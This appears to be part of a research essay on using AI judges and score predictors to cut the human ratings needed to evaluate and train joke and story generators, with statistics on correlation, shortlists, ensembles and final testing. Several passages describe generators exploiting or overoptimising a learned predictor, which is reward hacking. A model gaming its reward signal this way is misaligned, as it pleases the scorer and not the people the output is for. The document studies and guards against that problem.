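A judge whose verdicts are usually right doesn't necessarily save any human ratings. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on all 1,000 answers are also right 900 times. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken. Its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, so using its verdicts makes the human sample as informative as one 1.8 times as large. If the judge instead approved every answer, it would still be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would save no human ratings.

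If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gains on real data. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the human sample only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers in place of experts, the gain approached twofold for some chatbots but never reached it. Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the models they grade, and the limit depends on how their error rates compare.

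The theorem often doesn't apply to jokes. A generator that wins half of its contests has a score of 50%, and a judge that picks the right winner 70% of the time exceeds this. But the saving still depends on the correlation. If two generators win equally often and a judge is equally likely to err in favour of either, then

ρ = 2 × accuracy − 1

The caption predictor that was right on 82% of pairs would have a correlation of 0.64 and make the human sample as informative as one 1.7 times its size. On captions closer in quality, where it was right on 63% of pairs, the multiplier would be 1.07. The *LitBench* story predictor, at 78%, would give about 1.5. A predictor would need to be right on about 85% of pairs to double the sample's effective size. These figures are generous, because both predictors were tested against a crowd's verdict, and one person's choice is harder to predict.

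### Choosing from a shortlist

A predictor can save many more ratings when the aim is to find one very good joke, because nobody needs an accurate score for the bad ones. The predictor can discard most candidates, and people can then rate the rest.

Suppose the predictor's scores correlate at 0.5 with the true averages of 1,000 jokes, the scores and averages both follow a bell curve, and raters are as inconsistent as the headline judges. The 100 jokes with the highest predicted scores go to 30 raters each, and the joke with the highest average rating wins. The table compares this with other ways to choose a winner, with true funniness given in standard deviations above the average joke.

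| Method | New ratings | Winner's expected true funniness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people rate every joke | 30,000 | 3.04 |
| The predictor keeps 100, and 30 people rate each | 3,000 | 2.96 |
| One person rates each joke, then 20 people rate each of the best 100 | 3,000 | 2.85 |
| Three people rate every joke | 3,000 | 2.12 |
| The predictor chooses alone | 0 | 1.62 |

The shortlist gives nearly the same result as full rating for a tenth of the work. However, two rounds of human rating without a predictor do almost as well, so most of the saving comes from concentrating ratings on promising jokes. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 is about as informative as 1.3 ratings per joke. One with a correlation of 0.8 would be about as informative as seven, and would save correspondingly more ratings in the first round.

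People rating a shortlist can reject jokes that the predictor overrated. In the earlier example of a quirk that gave one joke in 200 an enormous bonus, the predictor's top choice from 1,000 jokes was no better than a random one. A shortlist of 100 would contain about five jokes with the quirk, and the other 95 would have scored well without it. This protection disappears if a generator has learned to put the quirk in every joke.

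People rate only the jokes the predictor keeps, so they can't correct it when it discards a good one. In the example, it discards the funniest joke about a third of the time. This does little harm when its errors are random, because other very funny jokes reach the shortlist. Systematic errors do more harm. For example, a predictor that underrates dark humour may remove every dark joke, and the ratings of the shortlist won't show this.

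One remedy is to add randomly chosen rejects to the shortlist without telling the raters which they are. If 5% of the rejects were good enough to compete, a sample of 20 would include at least one such joke 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so 95% of the time. The ratings of these rejects can also be used to improve the predictor on jokes it scores low. Neither using a shortlist nor adding rejects to it can correct the raters' own mistakes.

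### Training with few expert judgements

When the predictor's scores are used to train a generator, people have to keep rating because the generator's output keeps changing. Ye and Benton measured how many judgements this takes when Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word short stories and when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 plans experiments in AI alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend).

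Larger models served as the experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the plans. Each gave a written critique and a score out of 100. The predictor was a copy of the small model that wrote the stories and plans. Ye and Benton first trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, which raised its scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this improvement they could achieve with a predictor and fewer expert judgements.

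| Task | How the predictor learned from the expert | Share of the improvement achieved | Expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | It did not | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | A written marking guide | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on small batches of critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on large batches | 100% | 3 times fewer |
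| Plans | It did not | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Plans | A written marking guide | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Plans | Fine-tuning on critiques | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the number of judgements needed, but what remains is still a lot of work for human experts. For stories, 20 times fewer judgements is still roughly 7,500, which would take one person 625 hours at five minutes to read and grade each story.

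With the marking guides, checking the predictor's accuracy took far more human judgements than teaching it. A language model wrote each guide from only ten graded examples. For stories, choosing between guides took another 800 expert judgements, and each check on whether the stories were still improving took 100.

Human experts might need to provide more judgements than these models did. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only four or five points, and a group of human editors would probably disagree by more. No people read the stories, so the experiment shows only that a small model can learn from few judgements to write stories that Claude rates highly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and acknowledge that separate runs can differ considerably.

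The critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a story predictor on the scores alone, using as many examples as in the large batches, the generator began to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. A predictor trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. A score of 60 gives the predictor little information about why a story fell short, whereas a critique might mention the clichéd ending.

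Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes the same argument with the example of a judge who wants more cherries in a cake but records only 4 out of 5. The post describes a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its best attempts using written feedback. When used to design drug molecules, the method needed 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than a reinforcement learning method. Software generated that feedback from known chemical properties, so the result does not show how much people's comments would save. Listeners may also find it hard to explain why a joke isn't funny, and writing a comment takes longer than giving a score. If a comment takes five times as long, it has to replace more than five scores to save any time.

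### Keeping the predictor accurate

Ye and Benton's story experiment directly supports collecting new judgements on the generator's current output. They saved the predictor from each round of feedback and used each one to train a new generator from the beginning. The predictors from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, so testing them on those stories would not have revealed the difference.

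New judgements do not always help. Rewriting the marking guide produced little further improvement after the first round, even with fresh examples. Gwern rated new tunes in 23 rounds, and his generator still collapsed into repeated notes. Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to undo, so earlier versions of the generator are worth saving.

A cheaper precaution is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several predictors. If a weakness in one predictor makes it overrate a text, the others may not. Averaging helps only to the extent that the predictors make different mistakes. If three equally accurate predictors have unrelated errors, averaging them cuts the error variance by two-thirds. If their errors correlate at 0.8, it cuts the variance by only 13%. Ye and Benton averaged scores across their three best marking guides and across repeated gradings of each story. This brought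 the predictor's scores closer to the expert's, but the generator still overoptimised. All three guides ran on the same small model, which probably had the same weaknesses with each guide.

Disagreement within an ensemble might also show which items people should rate. Ye and Benton tried a similar idea by asking the expert about the stories on which the predictor's repeated grades varied most. This improved the predictor no more than choosing stories at random. A predictor can be consistently wrong, and variation in its grades does not reveal those errors.

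Many researchers also penalise the generator for drifting from the original model. In the synthetic experiments on overoptimisation, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and it can fail entirely when errors are heavy-tailed. In the story experiment, Ye and Benton used no penalty but updated the predictor often, and still recovered the full improvement. A practical advantage of the penalty is that applying it requires no human judgements. But researchers have to choose its strength, and only human judgements can show whether a weaker penalty would have produced better or worse writing.

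### Testing the finished generator

A predictor is least able to save the ratings that matter most, which test whether the final content is better than what the generator wrote before training. Ye and Benton found that the predictor's agreement with the expert fell during training, and the saving falls with the square of the correlation. If the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.2, a sample of human ratings goes from being worth 1.6 times its size to 1.04 times. Correcting for the predictor's average error still works if people rate a random sample of the new content, but it saves almost no ratings. Researchers should therefore plan the final test as though they had no predictor.

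The test should use a random sample of what the generator produces after training has finished. If the predictor will choose what the audience sees, it should choose the test content too. Raters should compare this content with the original generator's answers to the same prompts, without knowing which is which. If raters prefer the trained generator's answers 60% of the time, about 200 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer them 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800.

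Several choices by one person are not fully independent, because that person's tastes affect all of them. The loss is

effective number of choices = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where *m* is the number of choices each person makes and *c* is the correlation between two choices by the same person. If 20 people make 20 choices each and *c* is 0.05, their 400 choices are worth only about 205. Four hundred people making one choice each would avoid this loss, although a test for repetition needs each person to read several items.

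The new raters should not be the people whose ratings trained the predictor. If the generator has learned the original raters' particular tastes, their approval does not show that anyone else will like the result. They may also be tired of jokes like the ones they rated. The new raters should come from the intended audience and see the content as that audience will.

Researchers should also decide in advance how many ratings to collect and what result would make them stop training. Suppose they check the generator five times and stop if it looks significantly worse, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The opposite mistake is to continue after a bad result, hoping the next check will be better. Ye and Benton's rule for their marking-guide experiments was to continue training unless the expert's scores had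 fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check. A rule like this can miss a slow decline, so researchers should also compare each version with the best earlier one.

If researchers test ten saved versions and keep the highest-rated one, its rating is probably too high, for the same reason that the top-scoring joke is usually overrated. They need to test that version again with new raters and new content before reporting how good it is.
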